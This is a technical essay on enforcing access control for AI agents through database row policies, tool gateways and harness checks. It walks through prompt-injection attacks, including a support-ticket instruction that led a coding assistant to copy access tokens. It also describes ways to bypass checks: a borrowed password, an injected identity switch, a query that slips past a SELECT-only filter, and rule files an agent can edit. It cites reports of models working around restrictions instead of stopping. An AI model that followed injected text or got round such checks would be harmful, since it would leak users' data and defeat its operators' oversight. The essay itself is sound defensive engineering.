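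Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which has banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Task success stayed close to its level without the defence. GPT-4o, now an old model, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent approved every proposed policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these results measure how well the model wrote rules without human review. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo would have needed approval, and when a person reviewed the policies there, no attack succeeded.

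Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text output. AWS's article and manual give no comparable attack figures for AgentCore.

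| | PostgreSQL | Cedar in AgentCore | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule tests | a row of a table | a tool call | a tool call |
| Grants access | permissive policy | `permit` | `allow` |
| Narrows access | restrictive policy | `forbid` | `forbid` |
| If no rule matches | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Knows the user from | account or session value | login token or AWS identity | nothing; the rule names fixed values |

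### Columns and arguments

The logic of combining rules carries over to tool calls almost unchanged. Conditions are harder to transfer because they rely on a row's typed columns, whose meanings are fixed. For example, `amount` holds a number, and `amount <= 400` means the same thing for every row.

Some tool arguments are just as regular. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool has a list of its parameters and their types. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that AgentCore generates its rule vocabulary from this list, so an integer parameter becomes an integer in Cedar. A limit on a refund amount is then as exact as a limit on a column. The address in `send_email` works nearly as well, because the rule only has to test whether two strings are equal.

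The email's body is also a string, but that type places almost no limit on its contents. A rule can look for a pattern such as `500`, but the model can write "five hundred" instead. No pattern can reliably detect whether a paragraph reveals another customer's order. File paths have a different problem. A rule that allows any path starting with `reports/` also allows `reports/../keys.txt`, which leads to a file outside the folder.

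The argument of `query_orders` is a program written in SQL. A rule that refuses queries containing `tenant = 'B'` does not block `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 6`, even if that order belongs to tenant B. Determining which rows a query returns requires evaluating it, which the database engine already does. For this tool, the row policy is therefore the better place for the rule, and a gateway rule can at most restrict who may call the tool.

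AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how a rule can use a classifier to check free text. The classifier might estimate how likely a text is to contain an attack, and the rule can refuse calls that score above a chosen threshold. The threshold check is exact, but the score is a model's estimate, so the rule doesn't give the same guarantee as `amount <= 400`.

Developers can also redesign tools so that their arguments look more like database columns. Hong and colleagues tried this on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic patient records. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports their results. On ordinary tasks, agents broke the safety rules in 39% of runs when they had tools for sending raw web requests, and in 23% when they had a separate typed tool for each operation, with no checks added.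 On tasks designed to provoke violations, the rate fell from 78% to 62%. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) analyses written policies for agents in three benchmarks and finds that simple checks can enforce many of the requirements, often by validating arguments or asking the user to confirm.

One requirement in that analysis is to block all other tools until the user has logged in successfully. This depends on an earlier call, but Cedar evaluates one request at a time, much as a simple row policy evaluates one row. At the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language built on Cedar whose rules can also refer to the agent's earlier actions. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier approval or keep a running total under a limit.

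InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a mistake from the announcement. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers, makes it refuse the third.

PostgreSQL's manual warns of a similar race when a row policy looks up a user's clearance in a second table. Alice lowers Mallory's clearance and writes a new secret in one transaction, but a query that Mallory runs at the same moment can return the new secret under her old clearance. Rules that depend only on the current row or call avoid this problem.

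### Who writes the rules

In PostgreSQL, the table's owner is responsible for the rules and usually has only a few tables with a stable design. Agents have more tools and vaguer requirements. Hong and colleagues hand-coded checks for 23 of the 88 rules in the medical agent's written policy. AWS therefore lets administrators describe rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar.

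People make mistakes in this translation too. An example in AWS's own introduction to Cedar policies allows refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, measured how often models make mistakes when writing Cedar rules from access requirements in English. They gave each model 375 requirements, with the vocabulary for each, and one attempt to write the rules. They then checked whether the rules kept access within upper bounds and allowed the required access.

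| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Cedar | 97.9% | 100% |
| Passed every check | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Too-loose checks failed | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Too-strict checks failed | 20.3% | 12.4% |

The models can use the policy language but get the logic wrong. In one example, only finance managers may pay invoices, and only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company's network. A natural attempt uses one `permit` for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the company's network. Because either `permit` is enough, a manager on the network can pay invoices outside business hours, although the exception should have waived only the approval requirement. As with the cap written without `AS RESTRICTIVE`, a condition that should have limited all access is missing from one of the alternatives.

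Both models erred more often by granting too much access than too little. Errors of the first kind are worse because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, they tend to go unnoticed. Default deny doesn't prevent them, because a broad `permit` overrides it.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on another set of 200 cases, each with a known correct policy. A model that wrote the policy directly matched the correct one in 66% of cases. In AutoCedar, a reviewer, who can be a person or a second model, first approves small statements of what each sentence requires. Software then assembles these into upper and lower bounds, and a solver checks the drafted policy against them. This process raised the share of matches to 89%. Three of the 22 failures were runs that didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy met its approved bounds but the bounds were wrong, usually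 because they required access that the correct policy denied. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with people as reviewers.

The two success rates for direct drafting, about a third and two thirds, come from different cases graded differently, so they don't give a general error rate. Both sets of cases also use requirements that a model wrote from structured templates. Vatsa and colleagues admit these are more explicit than real documents, so real requirements may well be harder. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) likewise concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the English reliably, not producing the code.

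Drafted rules can also be far too strict, particularly for tasks their author didn't anticipate. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that generates policies for agents and refines them on sample tasks. Without any defence, its agent completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks in one benchmark. That fell to 60% with a policy developed on the same benchmark, and to 10% with a policy developed on a different one. No attack succeeded under the transferred policy, but the agent could do little useful work.

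Mondl and colleagues' own experiment is harder to interpret. They had a model draft Cedar rules from the same 88-rule medical policy, added some rules transcribed from Hong and colleagues' tool code, and replayed recorded runs through them. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record, even among ordinary tasks that had already passed the handwritten checks. Mondl and colleagues present this as broader coverage of the policy, but the tasks were legitimate, and the experiment didn't measure whether an agent could still finish them. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The agents may have skipped those steps, or the rules may be unworkable for this job. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, report from field tests that developers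 switch protection off altogether when policies are too narrow.

### What analysis can and cannot catch

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. Software can therefore translate a set of rules into a logical formula and have a solver consider every possible request, where a test tries only a few. AWS runs such an analysis when somebody drafts a rule or attaches it to a gateway, and its engineers give examples of what it finds:

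- A rule that can never apply, because it requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum.
- A rule that always applies, because it accepts quantities of at least 100 and also quantities below 100.
- A `permit` for Gold customers' refunds under $100 that has no effect, because a `forbid` blocks their refunds under $500.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. One of AWS's rules allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. An editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule now allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that it used to refuse, and the software labels the new version "more permissive", even though its longer condition looks stricter. A comparison like this would also expose the cap written without `AS RESTRICTIVE`, since adding that cap to the table gives customers access to more rows.

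None of these checks depends on what the author wanted, and for the same reason they can't show that a rule is right. The faulty payment rules for finance managers contain no contradiction, don't allow everything and conflict with nothing. To catch the error, somebody has to state separately that nobody may issue a payment outside business hours. Let *P* be the set of requests that the rules allow, *D* the requests that concern payments and *R* the requests that this statement allows. The solver then tests whether

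*P* ∩ *D* ⊆ *R*

and, when this fails, returns a request that breaks it, such as a manager on the company's network outside business hours. Such counterexamples are useful to a model as well. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model that got 42.9% of the requirements right. When they told it only that its policy had failed and let it try again, it reached 45.3%. With descriptions of the failed checks and counterexamples, it reached 64.0%.

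The separate statement can be wrong too. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants the members of her band to be able to download her new album. If the vocabulary describes each user only by a role, such as "band member", then a member of any band can download it. No later check will detect the mistake, because every check uses the same vocabulary, which can't express whose band it is. They therefore guarantee only that a policy matches the approved bounds, and a person still has to check that the bounds are right.

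The analysis software also works only on what Cedar can express. It cannot analyse Dogwood's rules about earlier calls, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a trial mode for these rules, in which the gateway records what it would have decided without enforcing it. A few days of ordinary traffic in this mode should show where a rule is too strict, but will show that a rule is too loose only if somebody happens to make a request during the trial that the rule should have blocked.

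## Enforcement on every request, and its exceptions

A relational database can come close to complete mediation because its data is ordinarily read only through the database engine. The hosting firm's website, its reporting tool and its agent's `query_orders` all have to send SQL to that engine. Every SQL query also names the tables or views it uses, so the engine can work out which policies apply before it reads a row. But a check inside the engine doesn't cover somebody who copies the disk or a backup file.

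### The path of a query

Suppose the support agent is serving customer A. The policies `own_orders` and `amount_cap` are both in force, and the model writes a query with no filter on tenant:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE amount > 50`

PostgreSQL handles it in four stages:

1. The parser checks the grammar, looks up `orders` and its columns in the catalogue, and turns the text into a tree.
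2. The rewriter finds that row-level security is on for `orders`. It collects the policies for this account and for SELECT, combines them, and attaches the result to the table's entry in the tree.
3. The planner chooses how to fetch the rows, for instance through an index on `tenant`.
4. The executor confirms that the account may read the table at all, then fetches rows and tests them.

After the second stage, the query has the same meaning as

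```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant') AND amount <= 400)
  AND (amount > 50)
```

Orders 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the policies, and of these only orders 2 and 3 exceed 50, so the agent gets 160. Without the policies, it would get 730. If a query refers to `orders` twice, the engine attaches the condition to each reference, as INGRES did with row variables.

When an agent writes the SQL, an email might lead the model to end its query with `OR true`. Those words would stay inside the second pair of brackets, so the condition in the first pair would still have to hold. The model could do more damage by changing `app.tenant`, if its connection lets it run the command that sets this value.

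PostgreSQL evaluates the policy on each row before any condition or function from the user's query, so a function in the query can't pass on the contents of hidden rows. As an exception, the planner may run functions marked leakproof first if that is faster, because PostgreSQL's developers guarantee that these don't reveal their inputs.

### What escapes the check

The documentation lists several exceptions, and each has a simple remedy.

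| Exception | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Superusers | Row policies never apply | Don't let an application or agent log in as one |
| Roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute | Row policies never apply | Keep the attribute for jobs such as backups |
| The table's owner | Policies don't apply unless the owner sets FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY | Use another account, or set FORCE |
| TRUNCATE, which empties a table, and REFERENCES, which links tables | Policies don't apply | Withhold both privileges |
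| A table where nobody enabled the feature | Ordinary privileges open every row | Enable it on every table |
| A table where somebody disabled it | The policies remain but have no effect | Enable it again |

The engine's own checks on unique values and links between tables also bypass row policies, which can leak a little information. A "security definer" function runs with its owner's privileges, so one owned by the owner of `orders` can return all six orders to anyone allowed to call it. A view also reads its tables under the policies of the view's owner, unless its author chooses otherwise.

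Policies still apply when an agent sets the parameter `row_security` to `off`, but the engine raises an error whenever a policy would have removed rows, instead of silently omitting them. Administrators use this setting for backups, where missing rows would be disastrous.

Default deny in PostgreSQL therefore begins only when row-level security is enabled on a table. If the hosting firm adds an `invoices` table next month, gives `web_app` access to it and forgets to enable the feature, `web_app` can read every customer's invoices. The mistake is similar to forgetting a WHERE clause, but there are far fewer chances to make it. If there are 20 tables, and the error rate per table is the same as the rate per query in the earlier illustration, the chance of missing none is about 98%, compared with 61% for the 500 queries. An auditor can also find the gaps with one query, because the catalogue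 records whether the feature is on for each table.

### Stale permissions and flaws in the engine

The race between Alice and Mallory, mentioned earlier as a parallel to the three simultaneous transfers, depends on how the engine reads data while other people change it. Mallory has clearance level 2, and so does a row in a table called `information`. The policy on that table looks up the reader's level in a second table, `users`. PostgreSQL describes how the check can then go wrong:

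1. Alice starts a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together. She lowers Mallory to level 1 and writes a new secret into the level 2 row, but hasn't yet committed the changes.
2. Mallory queries the level 2 rows and adds FOR UPDATE, which locks rows for a coming change. Her query starts with a snapshot of the data committed so far, in which she still has level 2.
3. The query reaches the row that Alice is changing and waits.
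4. Alice commits. FOR UPDATE makes the engine fetch the newest version of the row, with the new secret.
5. The policy's lookup in `users` has no such clause, so it uses the snapshot. It finds level 2, and Mallory gets the secret.

This happens in READ COMMITTED mode, PostgreSQL's default. The policy's author can add FOR SHARE to the lookup, which makes it read and lock the current row in `users`. But ordinary users then need permission to update that table, and the extra locks can slow the system if many people use it. Alice can instead lock the whole `users` table while she changes it. Or she can commit Mallory's demotion first and wait for all running transactions to end before writing the secret.

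The engine itself has also had faults. To save time, PostgreSQL may reuse a query plan. If managers and clerks have different policies, a plan made for a manager contains the managers' policy, so the engine has to discard it when the application switches to a clerk's role. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10976* (2024) describes cases where it didn't. (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded security flaws.) The developers had fixed most such cases under two earlier numbers, from 2016 and 2023, but missed those where the protected table appeared inside a subquery, a WITH query, an SQL function or a view that runs with the reader's own privileges. In those cases, a clerk could read or change rows under the wrong policy. The developers released a fix on 14 November 2024 and rated the flaw's severity 4.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker has to tailor the attack to how a particular application switches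 roles and reuses plans. The hosting firm's website would have been safe from this flaw because all its queries run under the single role `web_app`.

PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* (2026) describes a related flaw. When an administrator removed somebody's role or changed its attributes, an open session could keep using the old policy from its cache until another event cleared the cache or the connection closed. Applications that pool connections may keep them open for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing old decisions applies to both flaws.

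PostgreSQL (2026) then announced fixes for 52 vulnerabilities on 12 November. According to the project's security list, one let certain INSERT commands read rows that the policies should have hidden. Another let DROP OWNED remove restrictive policies from tables the user didn't own. On the hosting firm's table, that could have deleted `amount_cap` and made order 6 visible to B again.

A database engine therefore doesn't enforce row policies perfectly, even after ten years of supporting them. But one update fixes a flaw for every application on that database, which is rarely true of checks scattered through application code. The project rated these row-security flaws between 4.2 and 5.4, and mistakes in setting up the policies have caused more harm.

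### Two failures in use

Lovable writes web applications from plain-English descriptions. Many of the applications it generated in early 2025 had no server program of their own. The visitor's browser sent requests straight to a hosted PostgreSQL database, such as one from Supabase, with a key that anyone could read in the page's traffic. Palmer (2025) points out in *CVE-2025-48757* that this design can be safe, but that row policies are then the only protection.

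Matt Palmer, who then worked for Lovable's rival Replit, and his colleague Kody Low tested how often the protection was missing. Their script opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the requests they made to outside services, and changed each one to a request for all the data. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that the script found 303 inadequately protected endpoints (web addresses that accept requests) in 170 of these projects (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

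The script didn't log in or go past the homepage, so it may have missed other vulnerabilities. But three of the six endpoints Palmer gives as examples are functions that return keys or tokens. A row policy on a table doesn't directly control those functions, so the 10.3% covers more than missing row policies.

Some projects had no policies, and others had policies that didn't do what the application needed. In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan, but it checked only that some policy existed. A policy with `USING (true)` passes such a scan and allows access to every row. In May, Palmer returned to Linkable, the site where he had first noticed the problem. Its policies now seemed to work for logged-in visitors. But when he removed the login information from his request, he could read and write freely as an anonymous visitor, and he added a record marked "paid" without paying.

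Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3. Whoever should have prevented the flaw, it arises because row-level security is off until somebody enables it, and the people who need to do so may never have heard of it. Palmer recommends enabling row-level security on every table, writing specific policies, and testing them by requesting forbidden data, both as an anonymous visitor and as another user.

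The second case also involved Supabase, but even flawless policies would not have prevented it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a mid-2025 demonstration by the security company General Analysis of how an attacker could steal data through a developer's coding assistant. A developer asks the assistant, Cursor, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, a program that offers database operations to agents as tools. One ticket contains an instruction to read a private table of access tokens and copy its contents into the ticket. Cursor does so, and the attacker reads the tokens there.

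The assistant had connected as `service_role`, a role exempt from row policies. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that its MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both statements are true because the database engine applied its rules correctly, and those rules exempt `service_role`. Supabase reports no case of a customer losing data this way.

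Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings against following instructions in them, which reduced the risk without removing it. It now advises developers to keep agents away from live customer data and to approve each tool call by hand, though it expects them to tire of approving. It also offers a read-only mode, which, as Willison notes, stops the attacker from getting the tokens out through the database, but the agent can still read them. Of the company's planned work, only a server that uses the customer's existing permissions and row policies deals with the cause directly. That server would have stopped this attack if the agent's role had no right to read the token table.

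### Database, gateway or harness

A check on an agent can go in the database, in the harness, or in a gateway between the harness and the tools, such as the AgentCore gateway. A check closer to the model can take more into account, but it can be bypassed in more ways.

The harness handles the user's request, the whole conversation and every tool call, but this context doesn't help if the check runs only when the model calls it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an elaborate prompt that tells an agent how to protect private information. When the agent receives a request for information, it must verify who is asking, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for a reply. In the paper's example, Emily wants her former husband's diagnosis. She creates a shared document and asks the agent to fill in its section. The model treats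 this as ordinary teamwork and writes the details into the document without starting the consent procedure.

Three attacks of this sort extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the prompt was designed to resist. Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the model identifies a privacy risk. FlowSeal reduced the share of items leaked by the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and no attack leaked more than 3.3%. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still uses a language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, but does not give that model access to the conversation.

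These results are good evidence for a mandatory check over a voluntary one. They don't cover every agent, because Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection and assume that the tools work correctly and that nobody can modify the agent or its environment.

A gateway can inspect each call's tool, arguments and caller, but it can't determine which rows `query_orders` will return. More importantly, it covers only the calls that pass through it. If the harness runs shell commands on its own machine, the gateway doesn't receive them.

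The checks in a tool server can also be flawed. Datadog Security Labs found that a widely known tool server for PostgreSQL, written by Anthropic as a read-only example and since archived, let callers run arbitrary SQL. Such checks therefore don't replace a database account with limited rights.

Row policies apply however the query arrives, but the database engine has no information about the user's purpose and can't control the rows after returning them. pg_policy (2026), a PostgreSQL extension, tries to address both limits by storing rules about tool calls in the database beside the row policies. Its developers are promoting their own software, but they correctly argue that a read-only account can still copy 40 million rows into a prompt and that row policies don't stop an agent from calling an export tool 200 times an hour.

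Their design moves the decision into the database but leaves part of the enforcement outside. A small adapter in the tool server requests a decision from the extension and must enforce it. An agent that connects to the database without going through the adapter is restricted only by the row policies and ordinary privileges. The developers acknowledge that superusers and BYPASSRLS roles bypass those as well.

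The differences grow when the agent has general tools or finds a password or key other than the one it was given.

| | Row policies in the database | Tool gateway | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check can inspect | the query, the rows, the account | the tool, its arguments, the caller | the conversation and every tool call |
| With a shell | covers new connections, but not copies of data in files | misses commands run outside it | covers the text of a command, but not what the program then does |
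| With a browser | covers the website's queries, under the website's account | misses clicks, unless the browser runs behind the gateway | covers each click, but not its effect on the website |
| With a second credential | applies that account's policies, or none if it is exempt | misses direct connections | misses a password inside a script |

Suppose the hosting firm gives its support agent a shell to diagnose server problems, and a configuration file on that machine contains the password of the account that owns `orders`. The agent can save a query in a file and run it with PostgreSQL's command-line program and that password. All three checks fail, because the harness receives only a harmless-looking command, the gateway receives nothing, and the row policies don't apply to the table's owner. If the password belonged to `web_app` instead, the engine would still apply the policies, but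 the agent could use its own connection to set `app.tenant` to B.

An agent can bypass a restriction without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which the company's models worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so blocking one path helps only if the others are blocked too.

Closing them depends more on credentials and network connections than on policy language. The firm can keep the passwords for the database and the mail account in the gateway, where the agent can't read them. It can run the shell in an isolated environment whose only route to the network is through the gateway. The gateway then becomes the only way to reach what it protects, as a database engine is by design. This is practical for an agent with two tools, like the firm's original one.

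A browser makes the check much harder to enforce. An agent that can open any web page can also send data out by typing it into a form or putting it in a web address. The firm can limit the browser to a list of approved sites, but the agent can still send data through any approved site that accepts comments or messages. For each general tool, the firm must therefore choose between narrowing what the tool can do and accepting that some actions will escape the check.

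### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

A policy can't constrain an agent that can edit it or switch off the check. PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner change or disable its policies, which is the right model as long as the agent's account is neither the owner nor a member of the owner's role. FORCE makes the policies apply to the owner too, but it doesn't replace this separation because the owner can remove the setting.

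A gateway needs the same separation between its administrators and the agents that use it. An agent that has a shell and finds an administrator's cloud password can rewrite the rules to allow a forbidden call, then make it. The danger is greatest in the harness, which often runs on the same machine as the agent's tools. If the harness reads its rules from a file in the agent's working folder, an agent that can edit files can change them. The harness should keep the file elsewhere, under an operating-system account that the agent's commands can't use. Progent requires approval for wider permissions, which serves the same purpose only if the model can't give the approval itself.

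An administrator also has to make sure the check is on. By default, pg_policy only records what it would have decided, so that a new installation doesn't interrupt a working system. Until an administrator changes the mode, its rules are not enforced, just as PostgreSQL ignores policies on a table with row-level security disabled. The surest test is to attempt forbidden requests from the agent's own account and machine, including its shell. An administrator who tests as a superuser will get all six orders whether or not the policies work.

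## Whose request it is: identity and delegation

The policy `own_orders` compares each row's tenant with a value called `app.tenant`, so it protects customers only if that value is correct. The engine can't verify this, because it authenticates only `web_app`, the account that the hosting firm's website and support agent share. Oracle A-Team's *Building Secure AI Agents with Oracle AI Database 26ai Deep Data Security* describes two people who query a personnel database through the same AI agent and both receive every employee's salary and social security number. The agent works correctly, but its service account can read the whole table, and the database has no information about who asked.

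### Telling the engine who is asking

One remedy is to give each end user a database role and log in under it. Policies can then test `current_user`, which comes from the login. INGRES and System R were designed around this arrangement, but it works badly with connection pools, because a connection opened for one user can't serve another. According to its manual, PgBouncer, a program that pools connections to PostgreSQL, can open as many connections as the pool size times the number of databases times the number of users. With a pool size of 20, one database and 1,000 customers, the maximum is 20,000 connections, compared with 20 for a shared account.

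The pooling program also becomes part of the login system, so a flaw in it can defeat identity checks. In October 2026, PgBouncer (2026) fixed a flaw that let an attacker who knew one user's password log in as another user, including a database superuser, if both accounts used SCRAM, a common authentication method.

An application can instead log in once and switch to each user's role with SET ROLE. *CVE-2024-10978* describes a PostgreSQL flaw in which a query could run as though the switch had never happened. Even without the flaw, an agent that writes its own SQL could undo the switch with RESET ROLE.

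Most shared systems therefore use a session variable, as `own_orders` does. Session context is the general name for such values, which an application attaches to its connection and policies can read. The danger is that a value may outlast the request it was meant for:

1. The website takes a connection from the pool for customer A and runs `SET app.tenant = 'A'`.
2. It runs A's query and puts the connection back. The value stays on it.
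3. Customer B opens the "total spent" page, whose programmer forgot the line that sets the tenant. The page gets the same connection.
4. The engine applies the policy with the value `A` and returns 200, which is A's total. B's own is 100 under the cap on amounts.

The engine has enforced the policy exactly as written, so it reports no error.

A programmer who remembers the line can still get this result. In PgBouncer's transaction pooling mode, a client keeps a database connection only until its transaction ends. A SET command on its own counts as a transaction, so the next query may run on another connection, which carries another customer's value. PgBouncer's *Features* therefore listed SET as never compatible with this mode. Since September 2026 PgBouncer has tracked the settings that PostgreSQL reports to its clients, but these don't include custom variables such as `app.tenant`.

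The usual solution is to set the value and run the query in one transaction:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.tenant', 'A', true);
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;
COMMIT;
```

The final `true` makes the value expire with the transaction. If a page doesn't set its own value, it now gets no rows or an error, so somebody will notice. Cockroach Labs puts these steps in a single function that hands out connections, so only that function has to be right, instead of each of the 500 queries. The function uses `set_config` because plain `SET` doesn't accept the customer's identifier as a separate parameter, and pasting the identifier into the command's text would again allow SQL injection.

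Oracle protects the value itself by controlling what can set it. An application context is a set of named values attached to a session, and an administrator ties each context to one procedure when creating it. Oracle's *Using Application Contexts to Retrieve User Information* calls the context secure because the trusted procedure, not the user, assigns the values. In Oracle's standard example, the procedure takes no arguments. It looks up the employee number for the name under which the user logged in and stores it, so users get only their own number however often they call it.

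This works because each employee logs in separately. If everyone shares an account, the application has to pass the user's name to the procedure, usually as an argument, and anyone who can call the procedure can pass a different name.

### When the agent writes the SQL

The website's programmers write both the line that sets the tenant and the query that follows, so the two deserve equal trust. With the support agent, the firm writes the line that sets the tenant, but a model writes the query. If the model's SQL can also change the tenant, the agent can choose its own identity.

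Google's *The Private Vault*, a programming exercise for its PostgreSQL-compatible database AlloyDB, has this weakness. The reader builds a personnel assistant for three employees. One policy lets people see their own row, and another lets managers see all rows. Before each query, the application runs a plain SET command to store the user's name in `app.active_user`. Alice then gets one row, her manager Bob gets three, and someone who isn't on the staff gets none.

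No model takes part in the exercise, since the application always runs the same fixed query. Google then asks the reader to imagine a model that writes `SELECT performance_review FROM employees` for Alice, and points out that the database would return only her review. That is correct for a careless query. But suppose that injected text leads the model to write this first:

`SELECT set_config('app.active_user', 'Bob', false)`

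If the agent's next query runs on the same connection, it returns all three reviews. Restricting the agent to SELECT statements doesn't help, because this is one. The sample code also logs in as `postgres`, the account the reader used to create the table, so unrestricted SQL could switch the policies off.

Oracle's agent workshop protects the identity better. Its agent answers questions about a shipping database for two users. The finance chief may see every voyage and the value of its cargo, while a fleet manager may see only voyages in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, without cargo values. At the start of each turn, the application calls a procedure, `set_eda_ctx`, with the user's name and clearance. It clears both when the turn ends, even after an error. When both users ask for the number of voyages in each region and the total cargo value, the finance chief gets four regions and a sum,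 while the fleet manager gets two regions and no sum because the cargo values come back as null.

Oracle notes that an injected agent can't write to the context directly, because the database rejects any write that doesn't come through `set_eda_ctx`. But the agent's own database account owns that procedure, and the model's queries run on the same connection, so the model could call it if the SQL tool let the call through. In Oracle's *Part 6*, the tool accepts only text that begins with SELECT or WITH, which rules out an ordinary procedure call. However, Oracle's SQL lets a query define a function after the word WITH, and such a function can call procedures. In principle, a query could pass the filter and change the identity in the context from the fleet manager to the finance chief for the rest of the turn. This follows from the published code and the rules of the language, but nobody seems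 to have reported such an attack. The model also has a tool that runs JavaScript inside the database, which the filter doesn't cover.

The workshop's policies also have the weakness of showing every row when no identity is set, so that earlier exercises keep working. An attacker would only have to clear the identity to see everything, and a programmer who forgot to set one would expose every row. Google's exercise returns no rows when the identity is missing, which is the better default.

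Google's exercise therefore fails outright against hostile SQL, and Oracle's workshop is protected only as long as its filter works. Both companies sell features that come closer to solving the problem.

Google's is the parameterized secure view, a view with a blank for the user's identity. For the hosting firm, it could be:

```
CREATE VIEW my_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT id, amount FROM orders
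WHERE tenant = $@tenant;
```

The application passes the model's query and the value of `tenant` to the database as separate arguments. The account can read the view but not the table beneath it. According to Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views*, the query can't use SET, change data or start certain background sessions. It also can't call the same function again with a different value, which would otherwise be the obvious attack. Google's tool server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, can take the value from the user's login token, and its *alloydb-ai-nl* documentation recommends this because the model then doesn't see the parameter. The protection depends on the agent supplying only the query, because an agent with a shell and the database password could make the outer call itself and name customer B.

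In Oracle's Deep Data Security, the database verifies identity using two tokens that the application attaches to its connection, one for the end user and one for itself. Oracle's *End-User Security Context* describes how the database checks that a trusted identity provider signed the tokens, that they are meant for this database, and that they have not expired, which typically happens after about an hour. The database then replaces the application account's privileges with the end user's. When the connection passes to another user, the database fully replaces the previous user's identity. An injected query could name the finance chief, but it couldn't produce a token with a valid signature. The workshop presents this product as the right solution for live systems, but used the older mechanism itself because its free edition of the database lacked the newer policy commands.

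### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its broad rights on someone else's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

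Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had the right to use that file.

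The support agent is in a harder position than the compiler. It acts for customer A, but the firm built it and gave it an account that can read every order, and it reads text written by strangers. If A asks for order 4, which belongs to B, and the agent fetches it under the shared account, the agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it has let A use rights that only the firm holds. Binding A's identity to the connection fixes this, because the database engine then checks the query against A's rights.

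Limiting the agent to A's rights doesn't stop it from obeying a supplier's email that tells it to send order 3 to an outside address. A may read order 3 and may send emails, so the agent can follow the supplier's instruction without exceeding A's rights. Hardy briefly mentions this as the companion problem, the Trojan horse.

### What a policy needs to know

For a person at a website, the user's identity is often enough. An agent's request raises more questions. The firm may want its agent to do less than A could do on the website, for example to read orders but not cancel them. A may want it to do less still, for this task. If *U* is the set of actions open to the user, *G* the set the firm permits the agent, and *D* the set the user has delegated for the task, the policy should allow only

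*U* ∩ *G* ∩ *D*

Oracle's *Deep Data Security Technical Brief* advises companies to register agents with their own identities, and to base the access of an agent acting for a user on that user's privileges and the scope the user authorised. It treats system agents separately. A nightly job that looks for overdue orders across all tenants, for example, doesn't act for any customer, so it needs its own rights.

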